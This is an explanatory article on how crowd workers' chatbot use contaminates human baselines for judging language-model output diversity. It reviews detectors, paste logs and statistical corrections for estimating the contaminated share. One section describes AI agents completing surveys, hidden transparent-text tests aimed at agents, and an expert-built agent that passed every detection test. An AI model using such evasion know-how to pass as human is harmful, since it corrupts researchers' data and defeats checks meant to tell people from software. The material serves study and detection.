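# Crowd workers' use of language models and its effect on human baselines for output diversity

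## How human answers are used to judge the diversity of model output

Crowd workers are paid by the task on online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Much of their work is labelling and rating, but they also write opinions, summaries, stories and ideas. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compare this writing with model output. They give the same prompt to a model and to a group of workers and see which set of answers varies more. A weakness of this comparison since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is that some workers have a chatbot write their answers.

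Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, and workers answer them in their own words. Output diversity, the opposite of homogeneity, is how much the answers to one such prompt differ from each other, across a group of people or a set of samples from a model. The human baseline is the set of human answers that the model's answers are compared with.

### Why a diversity score needs a human baseline

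Suppose ten people answer the prompt "name a use for a fork". Two of them suggest scratching your back. The other eight suggest combing hair, whisking eggs, planting seeds, crimping a pie crust, hanging up keys, propping open a window, making a wind chime and prising the lid off a tin. A researcher then gives a model the same prompt ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets back-scratching five times, plant markers four times and a wind chime once. The people produced nine different ideas and the model produced three. Without the human answers for comparison, it would be hard to tell whether three is a low number for this prompt.

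Some prompts call for few distinct answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked survey participants for the shape of a red ball, and 68.6% of those they did not suspect of using a chatbot answered "round" or "a circle". A model that answered "round" ten times out of ten would get the lowest possible diversity score, but that score should not count against it.

Human answers also help show whether a diversity score is high or low. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) asked 102 Prolific workers and seven models, each from a different developer, for creative uses of five everyday objects, such as a fork. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 means that all answers have the same meaning and values near 1 mean that they have little in common. The models scored 0.459 and the people 0.738. When the researchers kept only the one-word answers,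 the models' score rose to 0.708 and the people's to 0.850. Without the human score, a reader might take 0.708 to mean that the models' answers were quite varied.

Ten samples from one model are not quite equivalent to answers from ten people, even when the prompt is identical. Variation between samples depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that 20 samples at each of several temperatures from 0 to 2 stayed highly consistent on a judgment task. It attributes this to repeated runs of one model scattering around a single fixed judgment, whereas people differ because they interpret things differently. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in word associations, where answers are free. For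 every model and temperature tested, 100 repetitions gave less varied answers than 100 people did. One of the models, Qwen, gave fewer than five different answers to every cue word at temperature 1.

Human answers are not always more diverse than model output. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared how evenly people and models spread their answers over different words. People scored highest on two sentence-completion tasks, but on word association they came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 run at a high temperature. When scores are that close, a modest flaw in the human baseline could change the ranking.

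### Measuring diversity

Mean pairwise distance is the measure that matters most for what follows. It relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specially trained model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wenger and Kenett used a small, widely available embedding model that turns each text into 384 numbers. To compare two texts, researchers treat the two lists as arrows in space and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. One minus the cosine is the distance. For *n* answers with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs:

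$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

Ten answers make 45 pairs. In a crude version of the fork example, a pair scores 0 if both answers contain the same idea and 1 if they do not. Only one of the people's 45 pairs matches, so their average is 44/45, or 0.98. Sixteen of the model's pairs match (ten among the back-scratchers and six among the plant markers), so the model's average is 29/45, or 0.64. Real embeddings give values in between, since combing hair is closer in meaning to scratching your back than to whisking eggs.

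Word-overlap homogeneity measures how similar texts are by comparing their words directly, without embeddings. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) compared each essay with every other essay on the same topic, averaged the similarities for each essay, and then averaged those results over all the essays. One of their measures, Rouge-L, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less diversity. For summaries of the essays' key points, the average score was 0.1536 for people who wrote alone and 0.1660 for people who wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The difference is statistically significant but looks tiny, which is another reason to compare such scores only with each other.

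A count of distinct ideas is the easiest measure to interpret. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples per prompt from each of 20 models and grouped equivalent answers. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as a new story. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten. The researchers wrote the human reference answers themselves, eight for each of 100 prompts. They all worked or studied at the same institution, and they expected their answers to understate how much answers vary among people in general.

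These measures can disagree. "Comb your hair" and "untangle a fringe" have no words in common, so a word-overlap score treats them as entirely different. Embeddings would probably recognize them as similar, but can also place two different ideas close together because both concern the same topic, such as potatoes. Zhang and colleagues argue that both approaches often miss the kind of diversity a user would care about. Counting ideas comes closer to measuring it, but requires a way to decide what counts as the same idea. *NoveltyBench* used a trained classifier, which agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. Padmakumar and He grouped key points by Rouge-L, and the share of unique points in the same unaided essays fell from 98% to 54% as they loosened the rule for merging two points into one.

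### How crowd platforms work

Some researchers collect their human answers from students or colleagues. Crowdsourcing platforms give researchers fast access to many and varied people, and promise that every answer comes from a human. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe that promise as core to the platforms' appeal. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, mostly in language technology, and found 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 53 had used Prolific, 47 had used MTurk, and 58 had run studies to evaluate the output of models. Velutharambath and colleagues write that crowdsourcing assumes workers contribute "diverse, independent human inputs". Most studies take that diversity for granted, but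 researchers who build a diversity baseline are trying to measure it.

On Prolific, a researcher posts a study with a reward and an estimated completion time. A worker who finishes it submits a completion code, and Prolific pays the worker once the researcher approves the submission. Researchers must offer at least $8 an hour, and Prolific calculates the effective rate from the median time workers took. By default, everyone who completes the study gets paid, but the researcher can refuse payment on certain grounds, which according to Prolific can include exceptionally fast completion and failed authenticity checks. Refusals can also make a worker ineligible for future studies, because many researchers admit only people with a high approval rate. Xu and Malkin required a rate of at least 98% on both Prolific and MTurk.

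A study usually pays every participant the same amount. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, whether a participant wrote three careful sentences or three words. Workers earn nothing extra for thinking harder, and they can double their hourly pay by finishing in half the time. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, note that workers looked for ways to game such systems long before chatbots existed.

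The evidence that chatbots save workers time is mixed. Workers who told Veselovsky and colleagues that they had used one to summarise scientific abstracts spent 21.9% less time on the task than those who said they had not. In Xu and Malkin's survey, which asked for short opinions, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Copying a question into a chatbot and copying the answer back may take longer than typing a sentence, but it takes less thought, which may be why workers do it.

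### What workers say about using chatbots

Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants by Janet Xu of Stanford and two co-authors. Participants who used language models for open-ended questions most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used a chatbot when they found the instructions unclear. Xu and Malkin cite a smaller study with a similar finding, in which 17 online research participants said in interviews that they used chatbots to polish their answers rather than to create them.

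About two thirds of the Prolific participants said they never used a language model for such questions. They tended to give moral reasons, saying that using one would be inauthentic, harm the research, or be cheating.

The first set of reasons may not cover everyone, because it comes from people who were willing to admit using a chatbot. Someone who wanted help with a sentence can admit that more comfortably than someone who wanted the money for no work. Most of the workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught through strict behavioural checks did not admit it when asked. Franker accounts are rare, but *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) reports one from a paid interview about mental health chatbots. The participant conceded that he hardly used chatbots for that purpose. He explained that people like him read the recruitment notice, ask ChatGPT to play the kind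 of person the researchers want, and rehearse its answers in the hope of getting into better-paid studies. The study recruited outside the usual platforms, so it shows that this motive exists but gives little indication of how common it is among crowd workers.

### Polished answers, pasted answers and agents

How a worker uses a chatbot matters more for a diversity score than why they use it. Some workers have their own idea and use a model to help word it, which produces an AI-assisted answer. Others give the model the question and submit its response. This is a pasted answer, meaning any answer whose wording came from a model, even if the worker retyped it. A typed answer is one the worker composed without a model. Janet Xu makes a similar distinction in Zulkey's article. She is more worried about people who borrow a model's account of what others think, because the model then supplies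 a common tendency instead of one person's view.

A worker can also leave the whole study to an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, read the pages, tick the boxes and write the answers. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents among the participants they recruited in mid-2025. In February 2026 they told three agents to fill out their survey, ten times each. Perplexity's agent completed it every time, Anthropic's Claude completed it five times, and Google's Gemini refused every time. For a diversity baseline, an agent's free-text answers are equivalent to answers pasted from a language model, but the rest of the agent's submission may not contain any human views either.

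Rilla and colleagues reasonably treat workers' use of language models as a continuum with no clear cut-offs. For example, a worker who types five words and asks for a paragraph is somewhere between polishing and pasting. Researchers see only the finished text, so Xu and Malkin did not separate the two in their figures and counted any open-ended answer that a participant had written with a model's help. The distinction is still useful because an AI-assisted answer can preserve an idea that no one else in the group had, which a pasted answer usually cannot do. Whether assisted answers belong in a human baseline is a separate question. Here, the contamination share means the fraction of answers in a human baseline that are pasted.

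Answers that crowd workers paste from a chatbot may resemble each other more than answers they type themselves. If so, a baseline that includes pasted answers understates human diversity, and a model compared with it will seem closer to human diversity than it is. How much this matters depends heavily on the share of pasted answers, and estimates of chatbot use among crowd workers range from under 10% to over 80%.

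## Detecting answers that a language model wrote

To estimate how many answers in a baseline were pasted, researchers can examine the text, log how it was entered, or ask the worker. Xu and Malkin compared many of these signals in a realistic survey. In July and August 2025, they recruited 150 people on Prolific and 100 on MTurk and asked for their views on drones and privacy. A script on the survey page logged keystrokes, mouse clicks, browser tab switches, and any text that participants copied or pasted.

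Xu and Malkin had no ground truth about who had used a chatbot. They had hoped to get it from a pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 students to use one or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers. They also devised their detection rules after reading the data they applied them to. Their results can show which signals tend to occur together, but not how often each signal is wrong.

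### Paste and keystroke logs

Pasting is the obvious sign that a language model wrote an answer, but a single paste is weak evidence. Of the 199 participants who could paste (the survey blocked it for the rest), 30.7% copied or pasted something at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore used two narrower rules. The first flags anyone who copied text from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from outside it, as people do when they take a question to a chatbot and bring back the reply. The second flags anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question, to catch people who show the chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the question.

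These rules miss workers who retype a model's answer, who use a browser extension that writes straight into the page, or who send screenshots and paste only occasionally. They also wrongly flag people who draft every answer in a word processor. Xu and Malkin think retyping and drafting elsewhere are rare, because retyping saves little time and browsers already check spelling.

How strongly pasting suggests that a worker used a language model also depends on the task. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), MTurk workers summarised medical abstracts and pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but the text often came from the abstract itself.

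Another approach compares the number of keys a worker pressed with the length of the answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) did this for 928 Prolific participants. The tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked each flagged answer by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. This is good evidence that the text came from somewhere else, but not that it came from a chatbot. The method would also miss a chatbot's answer that the worker retyped.

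The best error estimate for a keystroke check comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The check flags unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting, while allowing for autocomplete. It flagged none of the 211 people who took the survey in person. It may wrongly flag people more often at home, where they are freer to paste from their own notes. Prolific, which has its own check to promote, warns in its help page *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* that home-made checks of typing speed wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

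### Asking workers

Xu and Malkin asked participants at the end whether they had used a language model, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific said no, including the few whom the paste rules had flagged. On MTurk, 38.8% of those who were able to paste said yes, and the paste rules had already flagged nine in ten of these. Some of those who said yes but had not been flagged may have been clicking at random, but a researcher would probably want to discard their answers anyway. Together, the paste rules and the question flagged 46 people, including everyone whose answers had looked suspicious in a manual review. These 46 are the "suspected users" in the comparisons below.

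Denial was also common in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, where only 11 of the 31 workers caught by strict behavioural checks admitted using a chatbot. Another 31 workers admitted it although neither their behaviour nor their text had revealed it, so asking workers directly identifies some users whom other methods miss.

Workers might be more honest about using AI if nobody could link their answers to them. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tested this on Prolific with a list experiment. Some participants read three harmless statements and reported only how many were true of them. Others read the same three plus "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people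 for whom the extra statement is true. That estimate was 14.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers asked directly, and the gap could easily be chance.

Both figures are probably too low. Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to the times at which those workers were taking studies. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the people in the list experiment and direct survey also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If they used it on studies at the same rate as the 408, about 43% of everyone surveyed should have reported using a chatbot on a study, even if nobody else had done so. Presumably many people forget, do not count minor help, or deny it even when their answer is anonymous.

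Donated ChatGPT histories are the closest available thing to ground truth for real crowd work, but they have gaps. A language model classified which conversations had helped with a study, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 submissions (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The histories include ChatGPT's responses but not the answers workers submitted. They also leave out other chatbots, which three quarters of the donors used more than once a month.

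### Traces of the chat window

Text copied from a chatbot sometimes includes traces of the interface. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted an answer containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label that appears when a user selects part of a reply. The participant deleted the words before submitting, so only the paste log preserved them. In 2023, ChatGPT's web page added four line breaks to a copied reply if the user dragged the cursor past the end of it, and *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* used these line breaks as a sign of copying from ChatGPT. Such traces are strong evidence, but most pasted answers lack them, and a redesign of the web page can remove them.

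Quotation marks may be a more durable trace. Straight and curly marks are different characters, and text copied from a chat window can contain a different kind from text typed into a form. Buschmann (2026) registered a test, *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, in which about 450 people write an ending to a short story and then say whether they used AI. The detection rule flags any ending that mixes the two kinds of mark or contains only straight ones. The registry entry gives no results. Desktop keyboards normally produce straight marks in a web form, so the second half of the rule may flag many typed answers. The rule also can't assess answers without quotation marks.

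### Time, tabs and odd questions

Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen chatbot use in their crowdsourced data, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign. The evidence that speed indicates chatbot use is weak. Xu and Malkin's suspected users were no faster than the other participants. Sehgal and colleagues found that submissions that took longer were more likely to involve ChatGPT, though longer studies also give workers more chances to use it. Extreme speed is more convincing evidence. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* flagged workers who finished faster than someone reading 400 words a minute and typing 80 could have.

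In Xu and Malkin's survey, respondents suspected of using a language model left the survey tab more often than others, as expected if they were getting text from elsewhere. But people switch tabs for many reasons, and a rule that flagged anyone with at least as many switches as there were open-ended questions had an F1 score of only 0.545 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets that are flagged. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups.

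Two odd questions separated the groups better. When asked "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?", 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. The other 153 participants tended to name relatives, friends or performers, and only one chose a scientist. When asked about the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of suspected users said "sphere" or "spherical", while most other participants said "round" or "a circle". Answers of more than one word were also much more common among suspected users (41.3% against 5.9%).

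These gaps are striking, but chatbots may not account for all of them. By Xu and Malkin's percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, while nearly all of the comparison group was on Prolific, so some of the difference could be between the two workforces. Plenty of people also know that a ball is a sphere, so that answer can add to a suspicion of chatbot use but isn't enough to establish one.

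Ordinary comprehension checks were more useful than expected. Current chatbots answered Xu and Malkin's check correctly, but only 67.4% of participants suspected of using a chatbot did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

### Human readers

Two researchers on Xu and Malkin's team independently rated how likely each participant's answers were to come from a model. Their agreement was 0.718 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less about how polished (0.629) and how detailed (0.470) the writing was. The paste rules and the direct question had also flagged 80% of the people the researchers suspected, all but six. Those methods had flagged another 11 people whom the researchers did not suspect.

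Two readers with the same wrong idea of how chatbots write will agree with each other, so agreement between readers doesn't show that they are accurate. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants who knew that some posts came from bots judged posts correctly only 42% of the time. Xu and Malkin suspect that their own readers did well because participants made no effort to disguise the text, and they do not expect that to last.

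Researchers who screen answers for a diversity baseline should not treat similarity between workers as a sign of chatbot use, because removing similar answers would itself raise the diversity score. Fourteen of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey took high similarity as such a sign.

### Trained text classifiers

Researchers can use a text classifier on answers that someone else collected without keystroke logs, because the classifier needs only the finished answer.

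The best-documented detector for crowd work is the classifier in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. The researchers fine-tuned e5, an embedding model, to tell human summaries from model summaries. The human examples were 724 summaries of 16 medical abstracts, which MTurk workers wrote for a study published in 2019. The model examples were 1,440 summaries of the same abstracts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Half of the prompts simply asked for a summary, and the others repeated the workers' instructions word for word, as a hurried worker might. In testing, the classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for human and model texts, was above 97%.

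The researchers then checked the classifier against the behaviour of 168 Prolific workers doing the same task. Without any keystroke data, it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and only 9% of the rest. It also agreed with GPTZero, a commercial detector, on about 86% of summaries in a second, larger study. The copying check is more convincing, because two text detectors can easily make the same mistakes. It also gives a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, the fraction of typed answers that a detector wrongly flags. That rate was about 9% if nobody who refrained from copying used a chatbot, and lower if some of them retyped a model's summary.

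The high test scores may not carry over to other tasks, because the test summaries came from the same task, models and prompts as the training summaries. In their earlier MTurk study, Veselovsky and colleagues trained a similar classifier on 12 of the abstracts, and it still scored 97% on the other four, so it did not depend on having seen the abstract. But a new kind of question or a chatbot released three years later is a much bigger change than a new abstract.

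The clues that classifiers use can be specific to one model. In *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of three German survey questions and reached F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote all the model answers used in training and testing. One of the strongest clues was "is", a casual short form of the German "ist" that Gemini used when playing an ordinary respondent. Another model might imitate casual German differently, and the classifier would then lose that clue.

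Detectors that haven't been tuned to the task do worse. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) ran six of them on answers from three surveys conducted before 2020, mixed with answers from newer models. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random model answer a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. When a model had written the answer from the question alone, the best detector on each survey had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.93. When a model had only polished a person's answer, no detector exceeded 0.74 on any survey. Detecting fully model-written answers more reliably than polished ones suits a diversity baseline, where the fully model-written ones matter more. When a model answered the whole survey in the character of a particular respondent, most AUROCs were close to 0.5.

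### Why short answers are harder

Many detectors compute a score for each token, a word or piece of a word, and average the scores over the text. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, just as the average of three dice rolls varies more than the average of 300. So if a researcher sets a threshold that few long human texts exceed, more short ones will exceed it by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the case where the typical human score does not change with length. For a threshold with false-positive rate α at length *n*₀, the rate at length *n* is

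$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\bigl(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\bigr)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations that gives rate α. At a quarter of the original length, a 1% rate becomes 12.2%.

They then measured the effect on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The figures below are for Binoculars, the best of the three detectors they tried, set to a target false-positive rate of 5%.

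| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, with the threshold set at 200 tokens | Model texts caught, with the threshold reset for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Resetting the threshold fixes the false positives, but the detector then misses most model text in answers as short as those in surveys. On one opinion question in Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer from people they did not suspect was 12 words, which is near the top of the table. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about individuals from a short-text detector alone. The false positive rate also depends on the kind of writing. At 50 tokens, a single threshold for another of Janga and Zhan's detectors flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

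It is also hard to interpret a result in which a detector flags none of a set of short texts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 456 comments from Prolific participants, and Pangram classified every one as human-written. The participants may not have pasted in any model output, or the comments may have been too short for Pangram to detect it.

One way around the problem is to judge all of a worker's answers together. Wang and colleagues compared each respondent with five respondents known to be human, using the length of the shortest answer, how much the answers varied in length, how closely they followed the wording of the questions, and how many optional questions the respondent answered. At a 5% false-positive rate, this method detected 27.7% of the respondents simulated by language models, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detector. It needs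 several open-ended questions per person, but many diversity studies ask only one.

### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the answers it flags if few answers are pasted. Take 1,000 answers with a contamination share of 8%, the proportion of people Xu and Malkin flagged in the basic version of their survey on Prolific. Suppose a detector catches 90% of pasted answers and has a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 72 of the 80 pasted answers and 46 of the 920 typed ones. Only 72 of the 118 flags are right, or 61%. In general, for a contamination share *s*, a catch rate *t* and a false-positive rate *f*, the fraction of flags that are right is

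$$\frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

The same detector's flags are correct only 15% of the time when 1% of answers are pasted from a language model, and 92% of the time when 40% are. When 8% are pasted, the proportion of correct flags falls to 27% if the detector catches only 21.6% of pasted answers, as Binoculars did at 50 tokens.

A detector's precision is the fraction of the texts it flags that a model actually wrote. This fraction depends on how many of the tested texts came from models, so the precision that developers report may not hold for other data. The e5 classifier's precision was above 99%, but models had written most of the texts that the researchers used to develop and test it. Its precision would be lower on real answers, most of which workers usually type themselves.

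Removing all 118 flagged answers in the example would leave only eight pasted answers among the remaining 882. It would also discard 46 typed answers, and if those are the plainest ones, losing them would itself change the diversity score.

### The platforms' own checks

Prolific offers researchers an automatic check for chatbot use in free-text answers. According to Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, it tracks more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs, and does not analyse the words. Gordon, who works for Prolific, reports a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6% in the company's tests. By the formula above, both figures can be correct only if roughly 30% or more of the test answers were pasted. If only 8% of answers were pasted, a check with that false-positive rate would be right about at most 94% of the answers it flagged, which is still very good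 if the rate holds outside the company's tests.

Prolific advises against using the check on tasks where people have to look things up, because ordinary research then looks like cheating. It also recommends one question per page, so that the behaviour can be linked to a particular answer.

Researchers cannot rely on a worker's approval rate instead, because a worker can use a chatbot often and keep a nearly perfect rating. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT, about the same as for other submissions. Among the ChatGPT submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, 60 had a payment decision on record, and researchers had approved all of them.

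The platforms make stronger claims about detecting agents, programs that complete a whole study by themselves. Gordon tested Prolific's agent check on 125 people and on 125 surveys completed by five agents, and the check made no mistakes. (Zero errors among 125 people is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%.) Among the alternatives, tracking mouse movements caught 94% of agents and wrongly flagged 4% of people. Visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of people, and classic attention checks caught only 32% of agents. CloudResearch, a competitor, also claims to have caught every agent, with no false positives, in its own tests.

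Both companies sell access to human participants, so they have an interest in these results. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), promises researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. The promise shows some confidence, but it covers only agents that somebody detects.

### Are agents taking surveys?

An agent that can complete a survey may still be unable to earn money on a platform. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that in most demonstrations a person gives the agent a survey link. To work unnoticed on Prolific, the agent would also need an account that passes identity checks and a believable history over many studies. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is fair.

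The agents that Xu and Malkin tried in February 2026 were easy to spot. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which the paste log recorded. Claude's agent filled in the boxes without producing any keyboard events, which typing would have produced. When the survey asked about AI use, the agents reported it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, whereas every human participant on Prolific had denied it. An agent told to lie might also deny it.

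Two large studies have looked for AI agents among real participants. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their check flagged 11–16% of submissions on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged submissions were poor, whereas the language-model agents the researchers ran for comparison did better than people on nearly all measures. The flagged submissions therefore looked more like the work of the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for years.

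Prolific funded that study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that an agent could pass standard survey checks. He objected that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not made its tool available to them.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues avoided this problem in their October 2026 study by using their own tests and publishing their materials. They began with 12 tests and kept the five that many agents failed but few people failed in person. Besides the typing check, these included instructions in transparent text, which only software would read, and questions that a model can answer but hardly any person can. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests, as did 2.4% of the people tested in person. The failure rate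 on Prolific was 6.0%, not significantly different from the in-person rate. It was between 8% and 20% on five other platforms and 41.0% among MTurk workers recruited through CloudResearch.

These percentages suggest that agents are rare on Prolific, and that most model-written text there comes from people using chatbots. They don't measure the share of agents, because a person who pastes or looks up answers can also fail the tests. They don't measure the share of pasted answers either, because the tests may miss someone who uses a model for part of an answer.

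Skilled developers could hide some agents from detection, but doing so is expensive for now. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert who knew all their tests build an agent, and the final version passed every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run to earn $1.

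## Estimating what share of answers come from language models

A detector flags individual answers, but to correct a diversity score, a researcher needs to know what share of the whole baseline came from language models. The flagged share can be higher than the true share, because the detector flags some answers that people wrote, or lower, because it misses some that models wrote.

### Three ways to turn flags into a share

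Classify and count is the simplest method. A text classifier gives each answer a probability of being model-written, and the researcher counts the answers above 50%. An answer at 51% counts as much as one at 99%, and one at 49% does not count at all.

The second method averages the probabilities. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the count gives 75% and the average gives 55%. The average is only meaningful if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers that score 0.6 really are model-written. Classifiers are often overconfident, so researchers first rescale the scores on texts whose origin they know. Those texts should resemble the new data, including in the share that is model-written, because the same score corresponds to a lower probability when fewer texts come from a model.

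The third method corrects a raw count for the detector's known errors. Let *s* be the contamination share, *f* the false-positive rate, and *m* the miss rate, which is the fraction of pasted answers that the detector fails to flag. The flagged fraction *q* consists of the pasted answers that the detector caught and the typed answers that it flagged by mistake:

$$q = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

Solving for *s* gives

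$$s = \frac{q-f}{1-f-m}$$

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 118 of 1,000 answers, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. The corrected share is (0.118 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.068 / 0.85 = 0.08, which matches the true share in that example. The raw count is almost 50% too high. The correction can't be used to identify which 80 answers were pasted.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how much of the web is model-written, calls this the Rogan-Gladen correction. It also describes a more cautious variant that only subtracts the false-positive rate. The result, *q* − *f*, is a lower bound on the share, because the full correction then divides by a number below 1, which can only raise the estimate. The variant is useful when the miss rate is unknown.

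Dividing also magnifies any error in the numerator, severely for short answers. Binoculars detected only 21.6% of model texts at 50 tokens with a target false-positive rate of 5%, so the denominator would be 0.166. If 8% of answers are pasted and the true false-positive rate is 6% instead of 5%, the corrected share is 13.5%.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Suppose the better detector, the one from the 1,000-answer example, flags six of the 50 answers in a baseline. The corrected share is again about 8%, but the 95% interval runs from zero to about 19%, even if both error rates are known exactly. Estimates for crowd work rarely include both this sampling uncertainty and the uncertainty in the error rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* includes both in its intervals by estimating the detector's error rates and the share in one statistical model.

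### Where the error rates come from

The best way to estimate a detector's false-positive rate is to run it on answers of the same kind from before ChatGPT, since every flag there is a mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with application essays, and GPTZero and Pangram labelled very few of them as AI. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate using the exact rule they will apply to the new answers.

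Researchers cannot use old texts to estimate a detector's miss rate, the share of model-written answers it fails to flag, because none of those texts is model-written. The admissions researchers could not estimate it from their data either, since they did not know which recent applicants had used AI. A researcher can have a model write some answers and count how many the detector misses, but workers may use other models and prompts or edit the result, so the miss rate for their answers may differ.

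*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) illustrates how editing can affect detection. Its researchers identified 49 survey answers by hand as probably model-written, but Scribbr's detector scored seven of them (14%) at 0%. The researchers suspect that participants had reworded those seven. The 14% can't be treated as the detector's miss rate, because the 49 answers were not confirmed to be model-written and they exclude any pasted answers the researchers overlooked.

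AI-assisted answers cause a different problem because the formula treats every answer as either pasted or typed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on scientific abstracts that models had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. If workers polish their answers with a chatbot and the false-positive rate was measured on purely typed answers, the formula will count many of the polished answers as pasted.

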